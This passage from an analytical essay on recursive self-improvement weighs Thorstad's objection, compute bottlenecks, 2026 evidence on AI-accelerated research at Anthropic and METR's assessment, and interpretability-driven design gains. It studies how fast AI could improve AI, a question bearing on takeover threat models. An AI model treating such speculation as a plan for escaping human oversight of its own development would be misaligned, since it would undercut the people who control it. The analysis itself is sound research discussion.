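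Self-understanding might even slow improvement at first. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so Yudkowsky thinks that an AI less capable than a human computer scientist might set off an explosion by making many mediocre improvements and using each one to help make the next. A careful project, he adds, might require its AI to understand itself well enough to prove that a change preserves its important qualities. He expects this requirement to cause a long delay and put the project at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. In the seed AI writings, self-understanding had been a source of both speed and control, but in this argument it provides control and slows improvement.

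### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that predicting such growth is an extraordinary claim without strong enough evidence. In most fields, good ideas get harder to find. His best-known example, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

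Supporters reply that growth models already include this effect. Even at $r = 1.2$, every doubling takes 78% more work than the last. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers get better, and human researchers, unlike AIs, don't double their output when the technology they work on doubles. In chips, the clearest example of diminishing returns, density doubled some 20 times over about four decades, while effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If cumulative effort grew in about the same proportion, $r$ for chips was close to 5, far above 1.

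Thorstad's second argument, which this reply doesn't answer, is that doubling computing power doesn't double intelligence. He expects intelligence to resemble chess programs, which, as Vassar had observed, need exponentially more computing for steady gains. Defenders can avoid measuring intelligence, since $r$ concerns only how much work a given set of chips can do. But then doubling the software level may only mean having twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, and a second team with the same training will often have the same ideas as the first. The derivation assumed that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. If they do less, growth is slower than the table shows.

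Thorstad makes a strong case against inferring an explosion just from the fact that smart machines can design machines. His case is weaker as a prediction that no explosion will happen, because the rate at which ideas get harder to find varies widely between fields, and chips are an example that counts against it.

### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of bottleneck with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work. The first hot dog also takes one unit, but each later one takes one unit more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 45 of them for hot dogs. Even if buns took no work, 54 units wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55.

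Economists describe the same problem with a formula for research output $Y$ as a function of labour $L$ and computing power $K$. In a simple version that gives both equal weight,

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other. Set $L$, $K$ and $Y$ to 1 at the start, keep $K$ fixed, and let $L$ grow without limit. If $\rho$ is −1, output never more than doubles. If it is −0.2, output can rise 32-fold. If $\rho$ is positive, there is no limit.

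In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used ten years of spending data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour could replace computing in AI research. Labour could easily replace computing in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. The data did not determine which version was right.

Davidson and others reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Critics answer that some ideas can be judged only in training runs close to the largest size, and that better software doesn't increase the number of such runs the chips can handle. A second reply is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Understanding could contribute most here, because a mind that could predict from its own mechanisms how a change would turn out would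 need fewer large tests. The self-editing models were far from able to do this. They relied on repeated tests, which ruled out many of their ideas.

### Measurements at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has published some evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. In a March survey of 130 members of its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI.

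Both figures overstate the gain, as Anthropic itself says. Lines of code measure quantity, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the fourfold gain were literal, Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely. In a review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, called the results little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR (2026) also guessed that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive for research and development as a whole to go twice as fast.

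METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the models instead. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. The main result, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

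The public part of the evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

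METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

We can't infer $r$ from a doubling of the pace. The doubling could be the start of a feedback loop, or a single jump that came when models learned to run experiments on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less likely. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent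 further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports this as a judgment about the next year. It counts against the compute objection in the short run. However, Anthropic removed its details about bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

### Code, experiments and ideas

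The speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from using AI to write code and run experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. An Anthropic employee similarly said that people came up with ideas, which models implemented and tested about ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task requires a thorough understanding of programming and hardware, but the model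 doesn't need to understand itself, because the code trains a different model. A competitor's AI with the same skill could speed it up just as well.

Models have also begun to choose experiments. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one reliably. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Their method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

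Anthropic tested judgment more directly by having models suggest what to do at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. It preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well.

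Models do much worse when they have to work out what would answer a question. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers without seeing the papers. The people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

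Salvaggio concludes that developers have trained models specifically on tasks with answers a computer can check, so better scores on such tasks don't show that models are gaining the other abilities self-improvement needs. This caution also applies to METR's figure, which comes mostly from well-specified tasks. But much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks. Anthropic argues that progress comes mostly from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart.

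The uneven abilities also help explain why people feel so much faster than their company is. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while the models improved only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, accounts for a gap of this size. If AI makes a share $p$ of a process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes

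$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/12}$$

times as fast. At $p = 0.55$ that is about 2, and even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2.2. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If AI takes over the remaining tasks too, the limit rises. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision.

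None of these accounts describes a model that found an improvement by examining its own weights or thoughts. Self-understanding may have played a part that Anthropic did not disclose, since it also withheld estimates of algorithmic progress. But in the public record, models work on AI the way skilled outside engineers do, and METR reports that they can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

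### When looking inside led to a better design

People have occasionally improved a design by studying what happens inside a network. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding to create a test for state-space models, an alternative to transformers that reads a text through a running summary of fixed size. These models were poor at recalling earlier words and at comparing words in different places, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It nearly closed the gap with transformers in predicting text, and a version that kept two ordinary attention layers did slightly better than a comparable transformer.

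Timothée Darcet and colleagues found a similar opportunity for improvement in image networks in 2023. A few patches of plain background had abnormally large activations, apparently because the network was using them to hold intermediate results. When the researchers added blank slots to the input for this purpose, the abnormal activations disappeared and the network got better at tasks such as marking which parts of an image belong to which object. In the same year, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues noticed that language models direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are, and break down when those tokens drop out of memory. Keeping just four of them allowed models to process millions of tokens without failing.

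These cases are good evidence that knowing a network's mechanism can lead directly to a better network. The H3 work comes closest to the kind of design that the seed AI argument imagined, because the researchers identified a missing operation and built a part to supply it. But people used tools to inspect the networks, which took no part in the redesign. A model with the same tools might do this work faster, and it could study any network, not only itself.

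Each discovery also removed a particular weakness, as Astra's repair of the looping model did, so it counts as a one-time gain in the growth model. Interpretability research would raise $r$ only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, and three separate successes are too few to show whether it does.
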